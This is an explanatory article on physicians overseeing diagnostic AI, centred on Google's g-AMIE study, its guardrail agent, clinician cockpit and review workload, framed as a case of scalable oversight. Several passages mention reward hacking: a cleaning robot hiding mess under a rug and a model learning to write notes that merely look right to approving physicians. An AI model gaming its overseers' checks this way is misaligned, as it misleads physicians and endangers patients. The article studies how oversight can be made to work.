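# Physician oversight of diagnostic AI as a test of scalable human oversight

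## Background: overseeing an AI that may be the better diagnostician

In physician oversight of diagnostic AI, an AI system works out what may be wrong with a patient and a licensed physician reviews its work. The systems run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can hold a conversation. Some interview the patient by text chat, draft a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) and propose tests and treatment. The overseer is the physician who can change, approve or reject the draft. In Google's g-AMIE, for instance, the AI takes the patient's history and a physician decides what advice the patient gets.

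Formally, a physician supervises a diagnostic AI much as a senior doctor supervises a junior one, but the AI may be the better diagnostician. For about a decade, AI safety researchers have worried about people supervising systems more capable than themselves, and they have studied it mostly through thought experiments and small laboratory tasks. Medicine is one of the first fields where this problem has come up in practice.

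### Scalable oversight and its two difficulties

Researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the problem of supervising AI reliably when it may outperform its supervisors or produce more than people can check. The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), whose running example is a robot that cleans an office. The owner wants a result that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend that long on every training run. Designers therefore rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by hiding the mess under a rug. Oversight is hard in this example because the owner lacks time, even if the robot cleans no better than the owner could.

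In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) define the problem as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In their example, a language model has absorbed a lot of sound medical research and a lot of nonsense, and people with no clinical training try to get only good advice from it without consulting clinicians. Clinicians then evaluate the result. Ajeya Cotra proposed this design, which is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts. In 2022, the example took for granted that physicians were more capable than the model.

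The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate as difficulties, and each can occur without the other. If a clinic's AI writes two thousand drafts a day, the clinic has too few physicians to oversee it, even if the AI is plainly worse than they are. A physician with one case and plenty of time may still miss an error that rests on knowledge she lacks. Hiring more physicians helps the clinic but does little for her. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that people who are short of time or attention make simple mistakes. A rushed expert can therefore perform like a novice, which makes the two difficulties hard to separate in practice.

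Whether a weaker overseer can add anything is an open question. A small trial by Bowman and colleagues was encouraging. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while answering hard exam questions and questions about stories they had no time to read. They beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined those data and were less impressed. On the exam questions, participants who talked with the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the gain could be explained by people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the assistant's when they didn't. That only helps while people know things the model doesn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of 106 experiments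 in which, when the AI was better than the person, the pair typically did worse than the AI alone. A fair test of an overseer therefore has to include a comparison with what would have happened if everybody had simply accepted the AI's draft, which medicine has rarely needed before.

### How physicians supervise people

Physicians are used to being responsible for other people's work. In the United States, they supervise mainly nurse practitioners (NPs), who are registered nurses with graduate training in diagnosis and prescribing; physician assistants or associates (PAs), who train in general medicine; and trainees such as residents, who have a medical degree and are learning a specialty.

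How closely clinicians are supervised depends on state law, their employer and their experience. Under direct supervision, the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, is present while the resident works. As the resident improves, the attending may be nearby, then available by phone, and eventually may only review the case afterwards. Many NPs and PAs work under a collaborative agreement, a written arrangement with a physician that sets out what they may do and when they must consult. It often requires the physician to review some of their charts. In roughly half the states, NPs can also practice without a physician checking their work.

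All of these arrangements except independent practice, where training and a license replace the supervisor, depend on the supervisor knowing more. An attending who doubts a resident's diagnosis can question and examine the patient herself and reach her own view. Reviewing a sample of charts is useful only if the reviewer can recognize a bad plan. The assumption has not always held, since an NP with twenty years in a diabetes clinic may well know more about insulin than the family physician who signs the agreement. But that physician has other things to rely on, including an NP who can usually tell when a case is beyond her and will say so.

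### Evidence that the AI may know more

The clearest reason to doubt the assumption comes from AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that Google built for medical conversations. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann et al., 2025) compared it with 20 primary care physicians (PCPs) on 159 scenarios. The format followed the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), a test in which trained actors play patients from set scenarios. The actors took each scenario to both AMIE and a PCP by text chat, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialist physicians rated AMIE better on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it better on 25 of 26.

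AMIE's differential diagnosis was also more accurate than the PCPs'. AMIE always listed ten conditions while the PCPs listed about five on average, which gives it an advantage when a match anywhere in the top ten counts as a success, but its first entry was correct more often too.

A less prominent analysis in the same paper matters more for oversight. Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the PCPs' conversations, and it diagnosed about as well from those as from its own. The physicians had asked good enough questions but drew weaker conclusions from the answers. An overseer who reads a transcript and judges the draft beneath it is mostly interpreting answers, which AMIE did better than the physicians. The comparison is limited because the PCPs were not used to seeing patients by text chat, and Tu and colleagues warn against treating the study as representative of usual practice.

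Treatment is harder to grade than diagnosis, because two competent physicians can reasonably choose different plans for the same patient. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin et al., 2025; published in *Nature* in June 2026) extended AMIE from diagnosis to treatment. One part of the new system talks to the patient. Another searches 627 clinical guideline documents, drafts four management plans and merges them into one, with citations. The study compared AMIE with 21 PCPs on 100 scenarios, each spread over three visits. Specialists judged AMIE's management reasoning non-inferior, meaning no worse than the physicians' by more than a small margin, and rated its plans more precise and closer to the guidelines. Palepu and colleagues had designed the scenarios around those guidelines, which probably favored a system that can read several of them at once.

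Here the overseer's lack of time looks like a more serious problem than any gap in ability. AMIE uses about six guideline documents per case, each typically 30 to 50 pages long. An overseer would have to read roughly 180 to 300 pages to check, against the same material, a plan that the system produced in about a minute. The citations shorten the job if the physician trusts them to cover everything that matters.

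Physicians can still catch problems, though. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes a sample plan for a fictional patient with an undiagnosed pheochromocytoma, a tumor whose hormones drive up blood pressure. The supplement acknowledges that the plan omits genetic testing, which could be appropriate, and does not explicitly consider whether the patient's blood pressure is already an emergency. It also mentions earlier work in which general cardiologists managed complex subspecialist cases with AMIE's help. Compared with cardiologists working alone, the quality of their management was higher in 64% of cases and lower in 3%. This comparison does not show how cardiologists using AMIE would have done against AMIE alone.

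Results from 2026 are mostly similar. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI model on the records of real emergency patients at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). The scores below come from Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). Jakob Kather and colleagues built MIRA, which orders tests and prescribes inside an isolated electronic record system. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it alongside AMIE. Microsoft's MAI-DxO simulates a panel of doctors who ask for information step by step before settling on a diagnosis, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

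| System | Cases | AI correct | Physicians correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | Emergency department records | 67% | 55% | Semafor |
| MIRA | Over 500 emergency cases, with an AI playing the patient | 87.8% | 78.1% | Nature Asia |
| MAI-DxO | 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% | ICT&health |
| MAI-DxO | 325 emergency department records | 80.3% | 46.8% | ICT&health |

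The rows are not comparable with one another, and the largest gap is the easiest to overinterpret. The 36.1% is for generalists who could consult reference works. The Korean report *Better than a doctor* (Park, 2026) gives a figure of 22% for generalists without reference works. It also cites an objection from the technology site TechCrunch that real hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams. That is a fair objection to any claim that AI beats medicine as a whole, but it has less force here because the physician who signs off an AI's draft in primary care will usually be a generalist.

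A better score in a simulation does not guarantee healthier patients either. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the MAI-DxO study did not establish patient outcomes. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, and Schaekermann (2026), in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*, reports that Google has launched a nationwide study in virtual care. The evidence so far supports only the claim that a clinic can no longer assume the overseeing physician is better than the AI at reading information and drawing conclusions from it.

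### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

"A physician reviews it" can describe very different things. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they see a risk. To intervene, people must understand enough to recognize that something is wrong and have the power to change it. The paper calls it an illusion of control when people carry the responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Four questions help to distinguish real control from the illusion.

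The AI might be allowed to do no more than collect a history alone, or it might also be allowed to give individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or management recommendation tailored to one patient, or even to renew a prescription. The overseer can at best correct mistakes in these steps after the AI has taken them.

Forms of oversight differ in when the physician reviews the AI's work. An attending in the room can interrupt the AI during the conversation. Under asynchronous oversight, the physician reviews the case after the AI's conversation has ended but before any individual advice reaches the patient. Retrospective review happens after the decision has taken effect and may cover every case or a sample. It can improve the system for later patients, but it comes late for the patient whose case is under review.

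The overseeing physician might see the patient, the full transcript, a summary, or only a finished recommendation. If the AI also writes the summary, a symptom it overlooked in the interview may be missing from the text the physician is supposed to check for such mistakes.

Oversight designs differ in what happens if the physician does nothing. In some, the AI's draft waits until a physician approves it, while in others it goes ahead unless somebody objects, much as a nurse practitioner's prescription under a collaborative agreement normally reaches the pharmacy whether or not the physician opens the chart. When physicians are busy, the default may determine the outcome of more cases than their judgment does.

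### How medicine differs from other oversight problems

Medicine is in several ways an easier version of the problem. The true diagnosis often emerges later, when a biopsy comes back or an antibiotic fails and the patient returns. A clinic can then find out whether an overseer's change was an improvement. Most people judging an AI's long research report can't expect that kind of feedback. The feedback in medicine is still incomplete, because many complaints clear up whatever the doctor wrote, and a patient who gets the right diagnosis at another hospital may never appear in the first clinic's figures.

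The harm from a wrong diagnosis is also mostly limited to one patient, whereas an AI agent with access to a company's computers can harm many people at once. But one model may serve thousands of patients and make the same mistake with each of them, while the errors of a thousand physicians vary more.

Physicians can also lose their license or be sued by a patient, while the contractors who rate AI answers for a technology company face neither risk. This legal exposure gives physicians a strong motive to be careful, but it also lets a clinic put a physician's name on a decision that nobody examined closely.

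Finally, nobody in these studies assumes that the AI is deceiving anyone. Bowman and colleagues want methods that would still work on a model that deliberately misleads its supervisors, whereas the physicians are looking for honest errors, such as omissions, bad inferences and confabulations (statements that neither the patient's words nor the record support). If physicians can't find those reliably, similar review seems unlikely to catch errors that an AI has hidden on purpose. The two kinds of error are not entirely separate, though, because a system trained on physicians' approval could learn to write notes that look right, for much the same reason that the cleaning robot learns to hide dirt under the rug.

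## How g-AMIE divides the consultation between AI and physician

Diagnosing patients and recommending treatment are regulated activities, so Google could not let AMIE advise people, however well it had done with patient actors. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) proposes splitting the consultation in two. A version of AMIE called g-AMIE (the g is for "guardrailed") interviews the patient by text chat but may not give individualized medical advice. It then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A primary care physician reviews both, edits them if necessary, and either authorizes the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

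The nearest human equivalent is the collaborative agreement. Some workplaces require a physician to co-sign the prescriptions, tests or referrals that a nurse practitioner proposes. g-AMIE's designers extended this requirement to every diagnosis and recommendation, and they wanted the physician to be able to co-sign after the interview. At the telehealth company Alan Health, a general practitioner has to rate each reply from a chatbot called Mo within 15 minutes and can take over the conversation. This gives the doctor close control, but the number of available doctors limits the number of conversations. A physician who oversees g-AMIE can see another patient during the interview.

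### Three phases of questions

g-AMIE has three agents, which are components with separate instructions, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model. The dialogue agent conducts the interview. Before each reply it processes the conversation so far, the instructions for the current phase and a running summary of what the patient has reported.

In the first phase, intake, the agent takes a general history covering the main complaint, how it developed, symptoms elsewhere in the body, past illnesses and personal circumstances. It moves on once it has enough information for a first differential diagnosis or reaches a limit on the number of turns. In the second phase, it tests that differential by updating its list of candidate conditions at every turn and asking questions that help tell them apart. This phase ends when the agent is confident in the list or reaches another turn limit. In the conclusion,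 it summarizes the case to the patient, asks for corrections and additions, invites questions, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.

By the middle of the interview, g-AMIE is already diagnosing, and the ban only stops it from telling the patient. A good history depends on having hypotheses to test, because they determine which answers to follow up. Vedadi and colleagues could have built a simpler system that worked through a fixed questionnaire and left all the thinking to the physician, but it would have had no hypotheses to guide its follow-up questions.

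One of the study's conversations shows why the last phase is useful. An actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with a peptic ulcer who had burning stomach pain after meals. g-AMIE asked about her diet, bowel movements, weight, medication and family history, but never about blood in her vomit. She said at the start that she had vomited twice, but she didn't mention that the vomit seemed to contain coffee grounds, a typical sign of bleeding in the stomach, until g-AMIE read back its summary and asked what it had missed. A clinician in one of the comparison groups, given the same scenario, asked directly about blood in the stool or vomit and learned about both the coffee grounds and black, tarry stools, another sign of bleeding.

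### The guardrail agent and the note

The dialogue agent has instructions not to give advice, but Vedadi and colleagues did not want to rely on instructions alone, because worried patients press for an answer and a model trained to be helpful may give one. The guardrail agent checks every reply before the patient sees it. If it detects individualized advice, it revises the reply, making at most three attempts per turn to limit the patient's wait. Vedadi and colleagues do not say what happens if the third attempt still contains advice.

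The guardrail agent works from a written definition of advice and 11 labeled examples, six acceptable and five not. The examples come from 100 earlier conversations in which AMIE was free to give advice. Three medical students had labeled all 1,309 turns in these conversations, and the model's classifications matched their labels on 96% of the remaining turns. This figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, because the students agreed with one another only 80% of the time and the final labels averaged the ratings of the two who agreed most. At about 13 turns per conversation, a 4% error rate per turn also means roughly one misjudged reply in every two conversations. However, some of those errors would be harmless false alarms, and the dialogue agent's own instructions should reduce how much advice the guardrail has to catch.

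The third agent runs after the conversation ends. It first writes the Subjective section (what the patient reported) and the Objective section (measurements and test results) of a SOAP note, using a fixed format with "N/A" wherever the conversation supplied no information. From these sections and the transcript, it then writes the Assessment, which contains a ranked differential diagnosis with reasons for each entry, and the Plan. Finally, it writes a message to the patient in plain language, with no fixed format.

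This order separates summarizing from inferring and follows how physicians told the designers they think through a case. It also lets a mistake in the first half of the note affect the second. In one case the agent missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, one of the main signs of cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), and then argued that cholecystitis was less likely because that pain was supposedly absent.

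### What counts as advice

Vedadi and colleagues define individualized medical advice as a diagnosis or a management recommendation. A diagnosis counts if it is specific, tailored to the patient's situation, and based on an interpretation of symptoms, medical history or test results. Recommendations cover treatment plans, medication, lifestyle changes, tests, referrals and any other intervention tailored to the patient's needs and goals. Because advice must be tailored, telling a patient that she probably has an ulcer would count, but explaining what an ulcer is would be general information.

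Amy Zhang asked in her interview whether this could be something serious like cancer, and g-AMIE replied that it understood her concern but could not give a diagnosis or discuss specific possibilities. This was an easy case, because any real answer, even "probably not", would have interpreted her symptoms. A few turns earlier, however, g-AMIE had told her that the coffee grounds could be "a sign of something significant". That remark interprets a symptom, though it names no condition, and a worried patient is likely to take it as a warning.

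In another scenario the patient reported a blood pressure reading, and g-AMIE replied that a more detailed log of readings would be helpful when available. This can be read as a question, which is ordinary history-taking, or as a suggestion that this particular patient monitor their blood pressure, which the definition seems to cover.

The most difficult example comes from a nurse practitioner (NP). A patient who had miscarried did not understand the words "complete mole" in her pathology report. The NP explained that a molar pregnancy is an abnormal growth of tissue that never leads to a viable pregnancy and can be associated with cancer. The NP added that the patient needed the care of an obstetrician-gynecologist and that somebody should be monitoring her pregnancy hormone level. Explaining a diagnosis that a laboratory has already made is arguably not the same as making one, and it would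 have been unkind to refuse to explain a word in her own report. The remark about hormone monitoring, read literally, is a recommendation for this patient, though it is also good advice.

The study's raters did not class the blood pressure log or the molar pregnancy as definite advice. On their five-point scale, "definitely" required a named diagnosis, investigation or treatment plan, and vaguer advice was only "probable". Their verdict on the NP looks lenient by that standard, since a hormone test is a named investigation. Other violations were clearer. For example, before the overseer had seen the case, one PCP told a pregnant patient on epilepsy medication that blood work was on its way and that it was important to adjust the dose.

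No wording of the rule would settle all of these. A definition strict enough to exclude the NP's reply would also deny patients explanations they could find in any encyclopedia, but allowing the reply would let an AI tell people which tests they should have.

### The comparison with clinicians

Vedadi and colleagues ran a virtual OSCE with 60 scenarios to test whether g-AMIE could keep to the ban and still take a good history. Each scenario's actor played it three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a PCP and once with an NP or PA. The clinicians were under the same ban. The researchers told the actors not to expect a diagnosis but scripted them to voice concerns and ask for one anyway, which made the ban somewhat harder to keep.

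The 20 PCPs were early in their careers, with a median of 4.5 years of experience. The other group was ten NPs (median 8 years) and ten PAs (median 6 years). After each conversation, the clinicians wrote their own SOAP note and patient message. Another 20 PCPs, who had a median of 12 years' experience and had supervised others before, acted as overseers. They did not know whether g-AMIE or a person had conducted the interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the outcome. Nineteen more PCPs rated the conversations, the notes and the overseers' decisions.

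*Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025), a summary of the study on Google's research blog, adds that the actors and raters did not know who had taken the history either. They may often have guessed, because g-AMIE wrote much longer replies and notes than the clinicians did.

The scenarios leaned toward difficult cases. The researchers took conditions from the earlier AMIE study and used Gemini to match them against British guidance on what PAs should be able to handle alone. They chose 30 conditions within that range and 30 outside it, using AMIE's and the physicians' earlier scores to make the selection harder on average. This was sensible for a study of oversight, since easy cases give an overseer little to do, but the percentages below do not represent ordinary clinical practice.

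| Measure | g-AMIE | NPs and PAs | PCPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations without individualized medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Conversations with definite advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Red-flag items covered | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |

### How well each group kept to the ban

The first row of the table means that, across 60 scenarios, g-AMIE had 54 conversations free of advice, the NPs and PAs had 55, and the PCPs had 43. g-AMIE therefore avoided giving advice about as well as the NPs and PAs and clearly better than the PCPs. When g-AMIE did give something like advice, raters found only one instance in the conversation, whereas some PCPs gave advice in as many as four turns.

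The zero in the second row is encouraging, but 60 conversations is a small sample. If g-AMIE gave definite advice in 5% of conversations, a sample of this size would still contain no such advice about one time in twenty. The study therefore can't rule out a rate of a few percent, which would affect many patients in a busy service.

Only one evaluator judged each conversation, which matters because the boundary of advice is unclear. The medical students' 80% agreement does not apply directly, because they graded single turns of older conversations, while the study's raters were experienced physicians who graded whole conversations. But 80% is low enough that a difference of one conversation between g-AMIE and the NPs and PAs is meaningless. The choice of rater is less likely to explain the gap of 11 conversations between g-AMIE and the PCPs.

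Vedadi and colleagues also had Gemini rate the conversations, and its ratings favored g-AMIE more strongly than the physicians' ratings did. Gemini's ratings add little evidence, because the guardrail agent runs on the same model. If the model doesn't recognize a certain kind of remark as advice, the guardrail agent will let it through and the rater will mark the conversation as free of advice. It is also unclear how much the guardrail agent contributed, because Vedadi and colleagues compare the complete system with people and report no results for the dialogue agent without it.

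The PCPs' poor performance probably reflects the task more than their ability. They are used to practicing independently, and medical schools teach students to connect the history to a diagnosis as they take it. A physician who orders a blood test in the middle of a conversation is normally doing the job well. None of the clinicians had training in withholding advice, whereas language models follow written instructions fairly well without special preparation.

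### The quality of the history

Keeping to the ban is useful only if g-AMIE still takes a thorough history. Each scenario had a checklist of ten red flags, symptoms that examiners considered important for ruling serious conditions in or out. g-AMIE covered nearly two-thirds of them, more than either group of clinicians. Raters also scored the histories on a rubric from a British clinical examination for physicians, and g-AMIE scored highest on every part, from the main complaint to medication and family history.

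The checklist probably exaggerates the difference. Vedadi and colleagues point out that nobody would expect even a very good clinician to ask about all ten items, and the examiners set no pass mark. An interviewer who asks more questions will score higher whether or not the extra answers change anything. A more practical measure is how often the overseers decided that a case contained enough information to send the patient a message. They sent one in 93.3% of g-AMIE's cases, the same share as for the NPs and PAs, and in 80% of the PCPs' cases.

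The actors also preferred g-AMIE, including on empathy and listening. Part of the reason seems to be that g-AMIE repeatedly acknowledged the patient's worries over many turns, while the clinicians typed short replies. In a chat, doctors have to type out the concern they could show in person by looking up from the screen, and many people under time pressure won't do that.

Clinicians did better on measurements. The actors could report findings such as temperature, pulse and blood pressure, but g-AMIE often left the Objective part of its note empty, and both human groups got higher ratings for that part. In the ulcer scenario, the NP or PA asked for vital signs and received four. Pulse and blood pressure help show how urgent the situation is when a patient may be bleeding internally.

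All of these comparisons put clinicians into a workflow designed for an AI. The clinicians could not physically examine patients and had no practice with the format, and the ban went especially against the PCPs' habits. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that physicians may reason less well when they have to withhold their conclusions, but they did not test this. g-AMIE does not have this problem, because it keeps its list of candidate conditions separate from its replies and the guardrail applies only to the replies. The NPs and PAs were also more experienced than the PCPs, although experience made no significant difference within their own group.

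Stutz and Harris warn that the results do not mean that g-AMIE is superior to clinicians, and that the study probably underestimates clinicians considerably. The results do seem to show that, in simulated text consultations, g-AMIE could collect a history that physicians could use while banned from giving advice, and that it followed the ban with most patients.

### What the ban leaves to the AI

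If the system works as intended, no diagnosis from g-AMIE reaches a patient until a physician authorizes it. Any wrong idea g-AMIE forms in the second phase of the interview stays in a draft, which is not sent to the patient if the physician does nothing.

But the ban only restricts what g-AMIE tells the patient. It still chooses the questions, decides when to stop asking, summarizes the answers, ranks the possible conditions and proposes the plan. The physician starts with a draft that already includes a likely diagnosis, and if she only approves it, the AI has in practice made the diagnosis. Whether physicians' edits improve the draft is a separate question.

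Questions that g-AMIE fails to ask are a particular problem because they are hard for the physician to notice. She can check an invented symptom against the transcript, but to spot that g-AMIE never asked about black stools, she has to think of the question herself. The long list of things it did ask may also make the history look complete. She can request a follow-up consultation, but only if she realizes something is missing.

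The guardrail agent checks for advice, so it does not catch badly chosen questions. Google's later systems use a second agent to improve the questions. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) describes AI co-clinician, which talks to patients by video. One agent, the Talker, conducts the conversation, while another, the Clinical Planner, tracks symptoms, candidate conditions and unanswered questions and directs the Talker to fill the gaps. In a study with 20 simulated cases, the full system did much better than a version without the Planner. *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, August 2026) presents a video version of AMIE that also has a planner, along with an agent that looks for physical signs in the video and audio.

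A planner of this kind might have asked Amy Zhang about bleeding early on, but the AI and the physician would still divide the reasoning in the same way. As an AI gets better at checking its own interview, it leaves fewer gaps for a physician to find, and the remaining ones are likely to be harder to spot.

The ban also delays urgent advice for patients who can't wait. After Amy Zhang mentioned the coffee grounds, she asked about further tests, and g-AMIE told her that a doctor would review the case and instructions would follow by email. The overseeing physician added a warning to that message: if the vomiting came back, especially with blood or severe pain, she should go to the local hospital rather than wait for an outpatient appointment. That was the right addition, but a real patient would have read it only after the review. If g-AMIE had told her during the chat to go to the hospital,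 it would have been giving the kind of individualized recommendation that the guardrail agent is meant to remove. A clinic could partly solve this by showing every patient the same emergency instructions at the start, since those would not be individualized. The instructions would have to be quite specific to help a patient who doesn't recognize coffee grounds as blood.

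## The screen on which the physician reviews the case

The overseer in the g-AMIE study never meets the patient. She works from a web page that Vedadi and colleagues call the clinician cockpit, so her contribution is limited by what she can read and do there.

### How physicians helped to design the cockpit

Google's researchers designed the cockpit with ten outpatient physicians, who had between 6 and more than 30 years of experience in fields such as family medicine, pediatrics and emergency medicine. In an hour-long video call with each physician, a researcher spent the first half asking how they use patient charts and make decisions. The physicians then imagined an AI that interviews patients and asks for approval of its diagnosis and plan, much as a resident might check in by text message before finishing a visit. They had 20 minutes to design the screen they would want.

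All ten preferred a SOAP note because they had trained on the format and could find things in it quickly. They also wanted to read the conversation, see how the AI had reached its conclusions, and be able to change any part of the note.

The finished cockpit shows the main complaint at the top, the transcript on the left, the four parts of the SOAP note in the middle and the draft message to the patient on the right. The overseer can rewrite the complaint, the note and the draft message. She then either sends the message with her edits (option A) or sends a fixed message asking for a follow-up consultation, again by text, because the interview did not produce enough information (option B).

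In the design sessions, the researcher had told the physicians that they could step in and talk to the patient. The cockpit lets an overseer request another consultation, but she can't call the patient on the spot or question g-AMIE about its draft. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that preventing physicians from questioning g-AMIE avoided some errors, since a chatbot may invent more facts or defer to the physician when questioned. They also think it made the cockpit less useful.

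### What the overseer can check

The transcript matters most for checking because only it contains the patient's own words. The overseer can compare every statement in the Subjective and Objective sections with what the patient typed. When g-AMIE overlooked a patient's abdominal pain and then played down an inflamed gallbladder, an overseer who read the conversation closely could have caught the mistake. The note alone would not have revealed it, because the note's reasoning was internally consistent.

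The Assessment gives reasons for each condition on the list, so the overseer can check whether the facts support them and whether the ranking makes sense. She relies on her own medical knowledge for this, and the transcript helps only with the facts. She can compare the Plan with the Assessment, for example to see if it includes a test for each dangerous possibility. The patient message needs a separate check, since it is the only part the patient will act on. If she corrects a dose in the Plan, she has to make sure the message gives the same dose.

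### What the screen leaves out

A transcript contains only the patient's answers to questions and what the patient volunteers. In the ulcer scenario, the overseer who reviewed the NP or PA's interview with Amy Zhang could therefore read about her black stools and her normal pulse and blood pressure, but g-AMIE's overseer could not.

Without those readings, g-AMIE's overseer could only add a statement before the warning in Amy's message that the recommendations assumed stable symptoms. This was sensible, but it left the patient to judge whether the symptoms were stable, which a physician would normally have checked.

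The overseer also cannot see or hear the patient. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* acknowledges that text chat removes intonation and body language, and that remote consultations normally use audio or video. A doctor in the room may notice that a patient is pale or short of breath before asking anything, and she can press on the abdomen to find where it hurts. After the study, the researchers interviewed seven of the overseers, who said they would always want to verify certain red-flag symptoms and examination findings themselves.

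Some of the other gaps would be easier to fill. The physicians in the design sessions expected to read the note alongside data from the patient's health record, which an actor playing a patient doesn't have. The overseers wanted the cockpit to state the setting, because a note for an emergency department differs from one for a family practice. They also wanted more than two options at the end, such as calling the patient back, scheduling blood tests or scans, and sending an ambulance.

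The limited options affect how to interpret the 93.3% approval rate for g-AMIE's messages, because the only alternative to approving a message was another text consultation. Some overseers might have preferred a two-minute phone call, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that a different interface could have led to different decisions.

### Long notes and the effort of editing

g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than those of either human group. The overseers didn't seem to hold this against it. They rated the experience of reviewing its cases as fair or better 80% of the time, compared with 75% for the NPs and PAs and 65% for the PCPs. But they also found the work tiring.

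Before the interviews, the seven overseers filled in a modified version of a NASA workload questionnaire. It covered reading the transcript, editing the note and message, and choosing what to do next. They described editing as mentally demanding, often because they were writing for several readers. The patient needs plain language, the next clinician needs an accurate record, and the billing department needs the right details. These visits were simulated and would not be billed, so some of this was probably habit. The Subjective section was particularly hard to edit because it often came as one large paragraph. The overseers wanted bullet points, with the current illness separate from the general review of symptoms.

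This evidence is thin because seven people were recalling work they had already finished, and the study did not measure how tiring they would have found an ordinary consultation. The complaint is plausible, though, and Stutz and Harris also attribute the longer review times to the length of the notes.

Many of the edits to g-AMIE's notes only shortened them, and the overseers often deleted the reasons for the differential diagnosis. Those reasons help a reviewer find a bad inference, but they are less useful to a colleague who opens the chart six months later. Because the cockpit uses one document for both the review and the final record, the overseer has to read the reasoning and then delete it. A version that showed her the reasoning but left it out of the record would save some of that work.

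Shorter drafts would not necessarily be better. Vedadi and colleagues found no significant correlation between length and quality ratings, and g-AMIE's drafts may be longer partly because it collected more information from the patient.

### Confabulations

Vedadi and colleagues report confabulations in 12.5% of g-AMIE's cases. PCPs misremembered something in 21% of their cases, and NPs and PAs did so in 14.3% of theirs.

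These figures can't come from all 60 cases, because 12.5% of 60 is 7.5. They match 7 of 56, 10 of 48 and 8 of 56, and the overseers sent a message in 56, 48 and 56 cases. If the percentages were calculated from those cases, g-AMIE and the NPs and PAs differ by one case, and even the larger gap between g-AMIE and the PCPs could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that g-AMIE made up details about as often as people misremembered them.

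Most of the confabulations were subtle, and it was hard to say whether they would have changed anybody's treatment. Vedadi and colleagues report that the overseers consistently corrected them. This supports putting the transcript next to the note, although the count can miss errors that neither the overseers nor the researchers noticed. A similar rate per case also means more work for the person checking g-AMIE, who has to read a longer note to find the same number of mistakes.

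### Review time and the number of patients

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took slightly longer than reviewing a clinician's, but about 60% as long as a PCP needed for a full text consultation in the earlier AMIE study by Tu and colleagues. A physician who only reviewed cases could therefore cover about 1.7 times as many patients (1 ÷ 0.6).

That number is only a rough guide, because it compares two studies with different physicians and different scenarios. Typing is also slow, and a doctor talking to the patient by video might finish the same consultation faster, which would make review look less efficient. But the overseers had no special training with the cockpit and would presumably get quicker with practice. Their review time also includes finishing the note, which a doctor normally writes after a consultation.

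Follow-ups reduce the gain. The overseers requested a follow-up in 4 of g-AMIE's 60 cases. If each of those patients then needs a full consultation with a physician, the average physician time per patient rises from 0.6 to about 0.67 of a consultation, and the multiplier falls from 1.7 to 1.5.

Either figure would help a clinic with a long waiting list, but neither would let physicians review as many drafts as the AI can write. Tu and colleagues told their actors to end each conversation within 20 minutes. If the 60% refers to conversations of that length, a review takes about 12 minutes. A clinic whose AI writes 2,000 drafts a day would then need 400 hours of review a day, or 50 physicians doing nothing else for eight hours. Without the AI, it would need about 83 physicians to hold the same number of conversations.

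To cover ten times as many patients, a physician would have to finish each review in two minutes. That is very little time for a transcript, a four-part note and a message, so a clinic that wants much larger savings will have to let its physicians read less of each case or review fewer cases.

### Asking for the physician's judgment first

The cockpit displays g-AMIE's diagnosis next to the transcript, so the overseer can see the AI's answer before she forms her own. An alternative is to have her judge the case first. Stanford HAI's *Doctors Receptive to AI Collaboration in Simulated Clinical Case without Introducing Bias* (2024) describes an early experiment with this order. Fifty doctors watched videos of actors with chest pain, recorded their assessments, read advice from a ChatGPT-based system and then reconsidered. Their decisions became more accurate, but because all of them judged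 first, the experiment couldn't show whether the order mattered.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians, 39 of them residents, an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases came from real patients and already included the history, examination and laboratory results. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working alongside a clinician.

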